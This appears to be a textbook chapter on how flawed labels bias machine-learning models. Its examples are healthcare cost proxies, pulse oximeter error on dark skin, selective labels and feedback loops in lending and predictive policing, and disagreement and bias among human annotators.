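Obermeyer and colleagues themselves call cost a reasonable choice. The programmes exist partly to save money, and the patients with the highest future costs might gain the most from them. Insurers measure cost well, whereas health has many dimensions and no single accepted measure. Predicting cost was also standard practice. The Society of Actuaries used cost prediction to judge the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms, and non-profit hospitals, universities and government agencies built similar tools. For some purposes, such as setting premiums, cost is not a proxy, because the insurer needs to know what it will spend.

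Eduardo (2026) argues in *From Data to Wisdom* that accurate prediction does not make a target the right one, an objection that also applied to the emergency admissions. In this case, even an organisation that cared only about saving money had a reason to change the label from total cost to avoidable cost. Care management programmes prevent the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, but they increase spending on primary care and help at home, so the money they can save is mostly avoidable cost. In the label experiment, the model trained on total cost captured 18.7% of avoidable costs, scarcely more than the 18.2% captured by the model trained on chronic conditions. The model trained on avoidable cost captured 21.5%, and the Black share of its top group was 1.5 times the share under total cost.

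The programmes are meant for the patients who would benefit most, and health systems assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs. Predicting illness with a better label does not test that assumption, which may be wrong for someone whose illness no longer responds to closer attention. To find out who benefits, researchers would have to compare what happens to similar patients with and without the programme.

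Chronic conditions are also an imperfect label, because a condition enters the records only when a doctor diagnoses it. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) uses data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, to examine the delay before a disease receives its diagnosis code. If Black patients see specialists less often, their diagnoses may come later, and a model trained on diagnoses would still understate their needs. Laboratory results help check for this, but only among patients who have had the tests.

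Other recent research studies the choice of target directly. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) develops one of the validity tests for use on prediction models. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) examines the choice of target in large language models used for high-stakes risk prediction. Such tests are useful because a new label usually takes more effort to develop than a new algorithm. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, developing a label requires people who know the field, can find the relevant data and have time to experiment.

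### An instrument that reads too high on darker skin

Cost is a poor measure of need partly because of how people and institutions behave, but a physical instrument can have the same kind of fault. A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a finger, that estimates what percentage of the haemoglobin in a person's arteries is carrying oxygen. It shines red and infrared light through the finger. Haemoglobin absorbs the two colours in different proportions depending on whether it carries oxygen, and the device converts the ratio into a percentage. This reading is a proxy for the oxygen in the blood. Measuring that oxygen accurately requires taking blood from an artery and analysing it in a laboratory machine, which is slower and more painful.

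Melanin, the pigment in skin, also absorbs light. In experiments on live pigs, *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* found that pigment made the red-light signal less sensitive to changes in oxygen. So when oxygen falls, the reading in darker skin falls less than it should.

Researchers have reported for four decades that pulse oximeter errors differ by skin tone, but many used race or ethnicity as a stand-in for skin tone, or judged it by eye against a colour chart, so the size of the error was hard to determine. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer, which records the light reflected by the skin. They tested five models of oximeter that England's National Health Service had given to COVID-19 patients for home use. The study included 903 patients in 24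 intensive care units, and the team deliberately recruited more people with darker skin than a proportional sample would contain. They compared 11,018 oximeter readings with blood samples taken at the same time.

At the same true oxygen level, readings were 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin, depending on the device. Even a difference this small matters because patients at home act on thresholds. The health service told them to seek medical help if the reading was 94% or lower and to go to an emergency department if it was 92% or lower. Martin and colleagues calculated how often a device showed more than 94% when the true level was 92% or lower. The five devices missed between 1.2% and 26.9% of such cases in patients with light skin, and between 7.6% and 62.2% in patients with dark skin. Depending on the device, the miss rate was 2.3 to 7.1 times as high on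 dark skin as on light skin.

An example shows how a small shift can have such a large effect. Suppose a patient's true level is 92%, and readings scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. About 9% of readings will be above 94% if the average reading is correct, and about 37% if it is 1.5 points too high.

In some respects the devices in the study did better on dark skin. They gave fewer false alarms, and because all five read too low at high oxygen levels, the upward shift could bring readings on dark skin closer to the truth. This is why the industry's usual measure of accuracy, the root mean square error, showed no consistent pattern by skin tone. It combines errors in both directions at all oxygen levels, but the danger is a reading that is too high when oxygen is low.

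Intensive care patients often have poor circulation in their fingers, which can worsen the skin-tone error, so the difference may be smaller among people at home. Only 16% of the blood measurements were at 92% or lower. The results also don't apply directly to the more sophisticated oximeters that hospitals use.

### How the error passes into a model

Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict which patients at home will have low oxygen the next day, using oximeter readings as labels. Suppose also that the oximeters miss 10% of real cases in light-skinned patients and 40% in dark-skinned patients, and never give a false alarm. If the model has unlimited data and its inputs let it tell the two groups apart, it will learn the rate at which oximeters record low oxygen, which is 90% of the true rate for light-skinned patients and 60% for dark-skinned patients.

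| True risk of low oxygen | Score for a light-skinned patient | Score for a dark-skinned patient |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | 36% |
| 40% | 36% | 24% |

A dark-skinned patient with a true risk of 60% gets the same score as a light-skinned patient with a true risk of 40%. If the hospital has time to call only patients with scores above 40%, it will call a light-skinned patient with a 60% risk but not a dark-skinned patient with the same risk. The test data would not reveal the mistake. Exactly 36% of the dark-skinned patients with a score of 36% have a low reading on record, so the model appears perfectly calibrated for both groups.

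An equal error would do less damage. If the oximeters missed 25% of cases in both groups, patients with a true risk of 60% would all score 45%, and those with a true risk of 40% would all score 30%. Every score would be too low, but the patients would still be in the right order. The hospital could still give a fixed number of places to the patients at highest risk, though a fixed threshold of 50% would miss everyone with a true risk of 60%.

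Now suppose that the devices again miss 10% and 40%, but the model has no information that separates the groups. If there are equal numbers of light-skinned and dark-skinned patients at each level of risk, it will learn the average and give everyone with a true risk of 60% a score of 45%. This treats the groups equally, but among patients with that score, 54% of the light-skinned and 36% of the dark-skinned would have a low reading on record. A developer who trusted those labels would conclude that the model exaggerated the risk for dark-skinned patients. Calibrating the scores to the labels for each group would build the oximeter's error into the scores.

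The readings can also do harm when a model uses them as a feature, even if the labels are correct. Suppose the true risk of needing intensive care is 20% at an oxygen level of 92% and rises by 3 points for each point that oxygen falls. A model trained mostly on light-skinned patients, whose readings are accurate, will learn this rule. A dark-skinned patient with a true level of 90% has a risk of 26%, but if the device reads 91.5%, the model will predict 21.5%. The model could learn to allow for the error if it had correct labels, enough dark-skinned patients and a record of skin tone, but it could not do so without any information about skin tone. Information about a group can therefore help a model to correct for a faulty feature when the labels are right, although it can also help a model to reproduce the error when the labels are wrong for that group.

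### Better light and slower rules

It would be better to correct the readings before anyone trains a model on them. Ordinary oximeters use light-emitting diodes (LEDs), which produce a range of wavelengths. *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* (Benner, Goel and Rea, 2026) used published error figures for Black and White patients to model the risk of undetected low oxygen, and examined how single-wavelength light could reduce that risk. A pilot study, *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, compared LED devices with a laser prototype. As oxygen fell, the LED readings on dark and light skin moved apart, but the laser readings on dark and light skin stayed nearly equal to each other. The prototype is for research only, and a pilot cannot establish how well it would work in ordinary care.

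Regulators could also require better tests. According to Martin and colleagues, the current international standard requires observations from only ten people and has no requirement about skin tone. It relies on the overall accuracy measure that failed to show a clear difference in their study. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first warned the public about the problem in February 2021. FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft published that January, recommends that manufacturers test new devices on at least 150 healthy people, with at least a quarter from each of three ranges of skin tone. It also recommends that they collect at least 3,000 pairs of oximeter and blood measurements, at oxygen levels down to 70%, and show that the device does not perform differently across skin tones. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, reported that the FDA also wanted makers of existing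 oximeters to check them, and planned to publish an online list of devices labelled as performing equally.

These tests would be a large improvement, but Martin and colleagues think the draft's limit on differences between skin tones may be too loose. For the oxygen levels they studied, it would allow a difference of 1.5 percentage points between skin tones 100 degrees apart on the scale they used. The largest difference in their study was about that size, across a slightly narrower range of skin tones, and came with large differences in missed cases. A device could therefore meet this criterion and still miss low oxygen much more often in dark-skinned patients. Limiting the difference in miss rates at the thresholds people act on would address this danger more directly.

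The draft has also moved slowly. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed pulse oximeters only among documents under construction. In October 2026 the agency made the final version a second-tier priority for the following year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). Manufacturers will not have to follow the guidance even when it is final.

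## Records created by the decisions they are used to guide

A bank has repayment records only for the people it chose to lend to, and it then uses a model trained on those records to guide its next decisions. This can cause two problems. Outcomes may be visible only for people who received one kind of decision, which researchers call the selective labels problem. The model's output may also determine where the next data come from, which creates a feedback loop.

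### Outcomes visible only after a yes

*Hidden Tails* (2026) examines 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. LendingClub granted 53,367 of them, and 8,644 of those borrowers (16%) defaulted. Nobody knows how many of the other 337,277 applicants would have defaulted. More than 180,000 of them had credit scores below 660, and LendingClub lent to no one in that range, so reweighting the loans it did make can't show how often those applicants would have defaulted.

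In bail decisions, courts learn whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge releases him. Child-protection agencies learn the outcomes only of the hotline reports they investigate. The same is true of welfare agencies that use fraud models, such as Amsterdam's.

The missing outcomes matter more when borrowers differ from other applicants with the same recorded features, which can happen when a loan officer knows something that the records omit. Suppose 1,000 applicants have no steady job. An officer lends to 100 of them because she has seen proof of their savings, and 5 default. If 270 of the other 900 would have defaulted, the default rate for the whole group is 27.5%, but a model trained on the bank's records will estimate 5%. If the bank then replaces the officer with the model, it may lend to all 1,000.

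Lenders often try to estimate the missing outcomes, a practice called reject inference. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines data from a German bank that received 9,780 applications, accepted 4,000 and saw 169 defaults. It concludes that the bank's data are not enough to determine how much to correct for the rejected applicants. It also cites a 2026 finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that repeated retraining with reject inference can raise accuracy while the true positive rate collapses.

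Checks on these models can be circular. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a credit scorecard for small Malaysian businesses. Its developers trained it on approved applicants and then used it to score the rejected ones. The scorecard rated none of them low-risk, which the developers took as evidence that the rejections were well founded. But they could not observe whether any rejected firm would have repaid, so the result shows only that the scorecard's ratings are consistent with the earlier decisions.

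Retraining can make the problem worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which a model accepts only one type of applicant, all of whom turn out well. The new data therefore never contradict the model, which can remain arbitrarily far from the correct one.

### What a drug arrest measures

Arrests depend on police activity as well as on offending, because the police have to learn of an actual or apparent offence and then find and detain a suspect. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac examined how much this matters for drug crime in Oakland, California. They built a statistical copy of the city's population and used a national health survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each area. The estimated rate of drug use varied little across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200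 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac then gave the police records to an algorithm published by PredPol, a large American vendor of software that predicts where crime will occur. They noted which places it would have chosen for extra patrols on each day of 2011. Black residents would have faced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, though estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups. They wrote that such software predicts "future policing, not future crime".

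They also simulated feedback by assuming that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. Adding those crimes to the records made the algorithm's predictions increasingly concentrated in the places it had already chosen.

The study showed what could happen, but it used no actual predictions from a police force, as the news site The Markup (2021) points out. PredPol has said that it does not use drug offences. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that she and her co-author chose drugs because an independent survey was available for comparison. Others objected that people don't always take drugs at home. Lum answered that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, and that the feedback result does not depend on where drug users live. The feedback result does depend on the 20% figure, which the study assumed and did not measure.

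### How a first imbalance survives

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses an urn of coloured balls, a standard device in probability theory, to show why the records do not correct themselves. Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime, but past records show six crimes in A and four in B, perhaps because police used to patrol A more. The urn starts with six red balls for A and four black balls for B.

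1. Each morning the police draw a ball. If it is red, their only officer goes to A, and if it is black, she goes to B. She therefore has a 60% chance of going to A.
2. She has the same chance of finding a crime in either district.
3. If she finds one, the police return the ball with another of the same colour. If she doesn't, they return only the ball they drew.
4. The next morning they draw from the updated urn. The district she did not visit has added nothing to it.

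| Where she finds the next crime | Chance | Records afterwards (A to B) | New chance of a patrol in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| District A | 60% | 7 to 4 | 63.6% |
| District B | 40% | 6 to 5 | 54.5% |

The average of the two new chances, weighted by their likelihood, is still 60% (0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11). The same is true after every later crime, so the patrols have no tendency to return to an equal split. District A keeps getting more records because the officer goes there more often.

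Luck can still move the split, mostly in the early days. Ensign and colleagues show that A's long-run share is drawn at random from a distribution that depends only on how many balls each area starts with. If A has six of the ten starting balls, it has about a 75% chance of ending up with more than half the patrols and a 27% chance of getting more than 70%. If it has 600 of 1,000, its share will almost certainly stay within five points of 60%. A longer history of biased records therefore makes the bias harder to shift.

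Small real differences in crime have a runaway effect on patrols. Suppose a visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, so B should get 52.4% of patrols. If patrols start out equal, B produces 52.4% of the new records. But once B gets 52.4% of patrols, it produces 54.8% of the new records, and so gets still more patrols. In the long run, B gets every patrol. Ensign and colleagues also simulated the two Oakland districts with the most recorded drug incidents. Based on estimated drug use, one district should have received 56.7% of patrols, but in the urn model it eventually received all of them.

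Their correction accounts for how often the officer visits each district. When she finds a crime, the police discard the record with a probability equal to that district's share of patrols. If A gets 60% of patrols and B gets 40%, they keep 40% of the crimes found in A and 60% of those found in B. Both districts then add new records at the same rate (0.6 × 0.4 and 0.4 × 0.6), and the split drifts towards 50%. This is a form of survey weighting, in which a record counts for less if police were more likely to collect it. When the team filtered the data entering PredPol's algorithm in the same way, its predictions fluctuated around the right ratio, though they remained noisy.

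With patrols split 90 to 10, the correction would discard the records of 82% of the crimes police found. It also works only if officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search more people per visit in A, the corrected data will still overstate crime there.

### Whether victims' reports solve the problem

PredPol's defenders say that its predictions rely on crimes such as burglary, which victims report, so the data do not depend on where police patrol. The urn model partly supports them. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, if reports reflect true crime and carry the same weight as crimes officers find themselves, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B 53.6% of patrols instead of 100%, close to the correct 52.4%. The error grows when crime rates differ more, but reports from places police do not visit keep all patrols from going to one area.

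*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analyses the main field evidence, a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day, either an algorithm or a human analyst, selected at random, chose 20 small target areas for burglary and car crime, and officers received a map of them. The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. There were about twice as many arrests in the target areas on algorithm days, but those areas also had more crime, and arrests per crime were similar or lower.

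The trial compared an algorithm with analysts who may have shared its blind spots. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot show whether arrests were biased to begin with, and the trial did not test for feedback over several years. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) reports that the trial's researchers also had ties to PredPol.

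Akpinar and colleagues tested the defenders' argument by simulating crime in Bogotá, Colombia, and found that victims' reports can misdirect police even without a feedback loop. They used a survey of about 10,000 residents to estimate the share of people in each district who had been victims of crime and the share of those victims who had told the police. The reporting rate ranged from 13% to 33% across districts. The team trained a model like PredPol's on simulated victim reports alone, with no feedback from patrols. Each day the model chose 50 squares of the city, each a kilometre wide, as hot spots. The district of Usaquén had the highest rate of victims and the lowest rate of reporting, and the model gave it only 20.4% as many hot spots as it really had. The district of Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, got 126.1%.

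Americans report more crime than that, but the rates vary by offence. Akpinar and colleagues cite 2018 reporting rates of 63% for robbery, 61% for aggravated assault and 25% for rape and sexual assault. The direction of the bias is also hard to guess. In one American study they cite, victims reported assaults most often when both the offender and the victim were Black.

A related argument is that arrests for violent crime are a fair measure of offending, since police have less discretion over whether to make them. Earlier studies found that the racial mix of people arrested for violence roughly matches what victims describe in a national survey, but this shows only that the averages are similar. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined how often police made an arrest in about 3.5 million violent incidents that they had recorded in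 16 states between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White.

| Offence | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

Recorded Black offenders were less likely to be arrested, contrary to what one might expect from the Oakland drug data. Much of the gap came from where people lived. For simple assault, the arrest rate was 26% in Memphis, where 89% of recorded offenders were Black, and 54% in and around Nashville, where 57% were. Within each city, the rates for the two groups were similar. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may work less hard on cases with Black victims, or that distrust of the police makes witnesses less willing to help.

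These differences matter because courts use risk scores that predict re-arrest. Suppose two people, one in Memphis and one in Nashville, each have a 40% chance of committing one more assault that police hear about. At those arrest rates, the person in Memphis has about a 10% chance of re-arrest and the person in Nashville about 22%. An accurate model of re-arrest would rate the person in Nashville as about twice as dangerous.

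The seriousness of a crime is a poor guide to the quality of its records. Murder records are fairly good, but rape is also very serious, and most victims never report it. About three-quarters of the rapes that police do record lead to no arrest. The study also omits incidents that police never heard about, and victims reported only about two in five violent crimes in 2019.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

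Feedback can occur even with simple crime maps. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used Baltimore's crime records to compare PredPol's algorithm with ordinary maps of recent hot spots. It simulated 300 days under eight combinations of police numbers, crime types and reporting. Patrols became less fairly divided between neighbourhoods over time in all eight settings with PredPol's algorithm, and in six with maps of the past month's crime. PredPol's algorithm was still more accurate and fairer on average over the 300 days.

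In a simulation of Baltimore, PredPol's patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when the system used records of aggravated assault, and towards White ones in most settings when it used records of all crimes. The simulation treated the city's records as a complete list of crimes and used the same reporting rate everywhere, so it cannot establish which neighbourhoods Baltimore over-polices. But it shows that results from Oakland's drug data may not hold for another city or crime.

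Evidence about systems in use is weaker. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) reports that the US Border Patrol scans licence-plate reader data and flags cars with "suspicious" driving patterns for officers to stop. This is a case of selective labels, because officers can find out what a driver was doing only if they stop the car. If the agency used the results of those stops to update the system, it would also create a feedback loop.

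*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists feedback among the risks of tools such as a knife-crime model at West Midlands Police in England, but did not measure the effect. It also cites The Markup's investigation of PredPol in the United States, which found that predictions were often many times higher in neighbourhoods that were not mostly white. The Markup analysed real predictions, but the difference could come from feedback, reporting or crime itself.

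*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) audited an online lender using one sample of people who took out loans in 2019 and another that included rejected applicants from 2021 to 2023. The second sample shows which applicants the lender rejected, but not whether they would have repaid.

### Ways to learn about the unseen cases

The most reliable remedy is to make some decisions at random. Suppose a bank randomly approves 200 of the applicants it would normally reject, and 60 default. It now has an unbiased estimate of that group's default rate, 30% with a margin of error of about six points, but it has also made 60 bad loans. A police force could send a tenth of its patrols to randomly chosen places and compare districts using only what those patrols record, though this would take officers away from places that may need them more. Courts have less room to experiment, because releasing defendants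 at random could put other people in danger.

Outcomes can also come from a source that the decisions do not affect, such as the health survey Lum and Isaac used, but such sources are often too coarse. In Bogotá, for example, Akpinar and colleagues divided the model's predictions by each district's reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the true number, but the model still often chose the wrong squares within a district.

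Sometimes the outside source is expert judgement. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies patients whose treatment determines whether anyone can observe their recovery. Experts estimated what would have happened to the patients whose recovery could not be observed, and the study evaluates its models separately on those estimates and on the known outcomes. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes using experts' decisions to fill in missing outcomes where the experts consistently agree, although experts who share a prejudice will also agree.

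Without new data, analysts can still calculate bounds on the rate for everyone, including people who were rejected or detained. If every rejected LendingClub applicant would have repaid, the default rate among all applicants would be 2.2%, and if none would have, it would be 88.6%. That range is too wide to be of much practical use, but differences between decision-makers can narrow it. Suppose two judges receive similar cases. The strict one releases 60% of defendants, of whom 10% reoffend, so if all defendants were released, between 6% and 46% would reoffend. The lenient one releases 90%, of whom 15% reoffend, which narrows the range to between 13.5% and 23.5%. This works only if the two judges' cases are alike.

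Getting a single figure requires stronger assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes that, among people with the same recorded features, selection is unrelated to the outcome, and that every kind of person has some chance of selection. LendingClub's records don't meet the second condition, because no applicant with a score below 660 got a loan.

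## Labels and categories assigned by people

Some labels come from later events, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. No later event settles whether a comment was insulting or whether a photograph shows a nurse, so developers pay people, called annotators, to supply those labels.

### How several answers become one label

Before annotators label a dataset, someone writes the categories and the instructions. Several annotators then judge each item, and the developers merge their answers, usually by majority vote. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, describe how this worked for ImageNet, an image collection some of them had helped build. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, saw a term such as "Burmese cat", its definition and a set of search results, and clicked on every picture that showed one. A picture entered the collection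 if enough workers agreed that it matched the term.

Suppose ten people judge whether online comments are toxic. Seven belong to a country's majority group and three to a minority.

| Comment | Majority-group annotators who call it toxic | Minority annotators who call it toxic | Share of all ten | Merged label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friendly greeting | 0 of 7 | 0 of 3 | 0% | Not toxic |
| A crude joke about football | 2 of 7 | 1 of 3 | 30% | Not toxic |
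| A sneer at the minority, in a phrase outsiders don't recognise | 0 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 30% | Not toxic |

All three comments get the same label, so a model trained on the merged labels will learn to treat the sneer like the greeting. Keeping the 30% figure would separate the sneer from the greeting but not from the football joke. To see that everyone targeted by the sneer objected to it, a developer needs to know who gave each answer.

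When a dataset keeps only the majority label, hiring more annotators from the same pool makes a minority's view less likely to appear. Suppose 30% of a large pool belong to a minority, all of them call a sneering comment toxic, and nobody else does. With three randomly chosen annotators, the majority label will be "toxic" 22% of the time. With ten it will be "toxic" 5% of the time, and with a hundred practically never. The labels become more consistent, which looks like better quality, but they no longer reflect the minority's view.

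### Who the annotators are

The majority can also call harmless speech toxic. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two widely used collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 labelled tweets. They estimated how likely each tweet was to be in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans though not unique to them. That likelihood correlated with the label "offensive" in one collection (0.42) and with "abusive" in the other (0.35). The correlations alone don't prove that annotators misjudged the dialect, because the makers of the smaller collection found their tweets by searching for terms from a database of hate speech.

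The team then trained a model on each collection. Among test tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the first model flagged 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English typical of White Americans. Yet its overall accuracy was higher for African American English, at 94.3% compared with 87.5%. This is possible only if annotators had labelled at least seven in eight of the African American English test tweets offensive, so that a model could score well by flagging nearly all of them. On a separate collection of 56 million tweets, the model gave tweets in African American English an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for tweets in White-aligned English. Sap and colleagues assume that tweets in the two dialects are equally toxic on average.

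In an experiment by Sap and colleagues, workers who saw only the text of tweets in African American English rated them as possibly offensive to someone 42.5% of the time. The rate was 33.1% among workers who also saw a note about the dialect, and 30.1% among those asked to consider the author's likely race. All the groups saw the same wording, so the original labels depended partly on what annotators did not know about the dialect or the author. The researchers acknowledge, however, that some workers may only have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

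*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that annotators' beliefs, but not their race, affected how they rated posts in African American English, so recruiting more Black annotators may not correct biased labels. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), which reviews this research, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. The review also cites a 2019 study by Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, who trained models on five sets of labelled tweets and found racial bias in all five.

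Most datasets keep only the merged label, so nobody can check them for such patterns later. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) keeps every answer, along with each annotator's age group, gender and ethnicity. It contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In one part, 173 people in India and the United States rated 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings for each. In the other, 123 Americans each rated all 350 conversations. The team discarded the answers of 19 of them for careless work, which left 104 ratings per conversation, compared with the usual three to five. The recruiters aimed for equal numbers from each combination of age and ethnic group. This is coverage in the sense used earlier, so the results don't estimate what Americans in general think.

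Annotators gave about 60% of the ratings in the smaller part as "safe" and 33% as "unsafe", and the rest were "unsure". Safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations and disagreed with the annotators' majority on 34% of them. The experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe" for 30% of the conversations, while the reverse was true of only 4%. A chatbot tested on these conversations would therefore appear much safer under the majority's labels than under the experts'.

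### Plain mistakes

Some labels are plainly wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for such errors in ten widely used datasets. They used trained models to find labels that looked improbable, then showed each of these items, or only a sample of them for the two largest datasets, to five Mechanical Turk workers. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. The estimated error rate averaged 3.3%. It ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to 10.1% for a set of quick sketches, and was 5.8% for ImageNet.

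These rates are too low because the models missed some errors. When experts examined ImageNet pictures that the models had not flagged, they found a problem with 16% of the labels, which suggests a total nearer 20%. But more than half of the pictures with problem labels fitted two labels equally well, and the alternative label was clearly right for only a fifth.

Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 image models on ImageNet and found that correcting the labels across the whole test set left the models' ranking largely unchanged. The ranking changed sharply only when they tested the models on just the images whose labels they had corrected. On those images, the large model NASNet fell from first place under the old labels to 29th under the new ones, while the small model ResNet-18 rose from last to first. They suggest that larger models had learned the annotators' habitual mistakes. The method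 may also explain part of the reversal, because the corrected labels were ones that a model related to ResNet-18 had predicted.

Wrong labels are more likely to lead developers to choose the less accurate model when a dataset has more of them. About 2.9% of the ImageNet pictures in this comparison had a wrong label with a clear correction. If that share rose to 9%, ResNet-18 would become more accurate than the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels, but a developer who had only the original labels would still choose ResNet-50.

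### Categories that no picture can show

Annotators who follow their instructions carefully can still produce bad labels if the categories themselves are bad. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words begun in the 1980s, and 2,832 of them were for kinds of people. In *Excavating AI*, Crawford and Paglen described a picture of a child in sunglasses labeled "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person" and one of a pregnant woman asleep on a plane labeled "snob". Other categories included racist and sexist slurs. Crawford and Paglen also trained a model on only the person categories and put it online as *ImageNet Roulette*, where visitors could upload a photograph of themselves and see how the model labeled it.

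Requiring workers to agree had not kept such labels out. According to Yang and colleagues, people tend to answer "yes" when asked whether a picture shows a given thing. Search engines also return the most distinctive pictures for a word. A search for "Bahamian" finds people in traditional costume, and workers can easily agree on those pictures even though most Bahamians don't look like that.

The ImageNet team applied two tests to the person categories. First, twelve graduate students marked 1,593 categories as offensive, such as slurs, or sensitive, such as religions or sexual orientations. Online workers then rated the other 1,239 from 1 to 5 for how easily they could picture such a person, and only 158 categories averaged 4 or more. "Gymnast" and "trumpeter" passed, and "vegetarian" and "epidemiologist" failed. The team announced in March 2021 that it had removed 2,702 person categories,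 28 more than had failed the tests (ImageNet, 2021). The removal did not affect the set of 1,000 categories that most researchers use, which includes only three kinds of person (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player).

In the second test, workers rated how easily a word brings a picture to mind, but the team needed to know whether a stranger could tell from a photograph that the word applied. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5.0, although nothing visible distinguishes a daughter from any other girl or woman. A model's accuracy would be no better as a test. The category "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, failed with a score of 2.5. A model still recognised its pictures 89% of the time, because many of them showed old artefacts.

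Crawford and Paglen welcomed the removal in a statement quoted by The Art Newspaper (2019) but doubted that technical changes to the data would resolve the deeper issues. The team itself asked whether even a category that passed, such as "bridegroom", might be full of cultural assumptions.

### One word for several populations

A category can misdescribe people by merging groups that differ, even if it is inoffensive. England's official *'National characteristics data' from 'Key stage 4 performance'* gives average exam scores at about age 16 by ethnic group.

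| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| All pupils | 45.9 |
| White British | 44.2 |
| **Asian, all groups together** | **52.9** |
| Chinese | 65.9 |
| Indian | 59.1 |
| Any other Asian background | 53.2 |
| Bangladeshi | 51.8 |
| Pakistani | 46.9 |

Pakistani pupils scored one point above the national average and Chinese pupils 20 points above it. If a model is given only the label "Asian" and predicts the average for that class, its prediction will be 6 points too high for the average Pakistani pupil and 13 points too low for the average Chinese pupil. An education department that used the broad class to decide who needs extra help might overlook Pakistani pupils from poor families. Those eligible for free school meals averaged 42.1, well below the national figure. The "White" class also merges groups. Its average of 44.6 includes Gypsy and Roma pupils, who averaged 20.0.

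Broad demographic categories can hide differences among annotators. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) found that South Asian women were more likely than White annotators to call a chatbot conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. If both groups were combined into one category of Asian women, these differences could cancel out. Narrower categories avoid this problem but have fewer people in each.

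### Alternatives to a single label

The simplest alternative to a majority label is to keep the distribution of answers and train the model to predict it. For the sneer in the example, the model would learn to predict 30% instead of "not toxic". This preserves the disagreement, but a website still has to decide whether to remove the comment, and a threshold of 50% would have the same effect as a majority vote.

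Another approach is to model the annotators. Davani and others, cited by Aroyo and colleagues, trained a network with shared layers and a separate output for each annotator. They found that it did better on subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech. Developers can then ask how a particular set of annotators would judge a new comment. The method needs many answers from each annotator, and it can't supply the views of people who weren't recruited.

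Developers can also choose whose judgement counts, for instance by weighting annotators as survey statisticians weight respondents. If the three minority annotators in the example together had half the total weight, the sneer's score would rise from 30% to 50%, while the football joke's would barely change, at 31%. For posts in African American English, *Annotators with Attitudes* recommends including annotators who speak the dialect or who understand that it isn't inherently toxic. Such choices are political, as critics may object, but an unweighted majority also gives some people more influence than others, depending on who signed up for the work.

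### Telling error from disagreement

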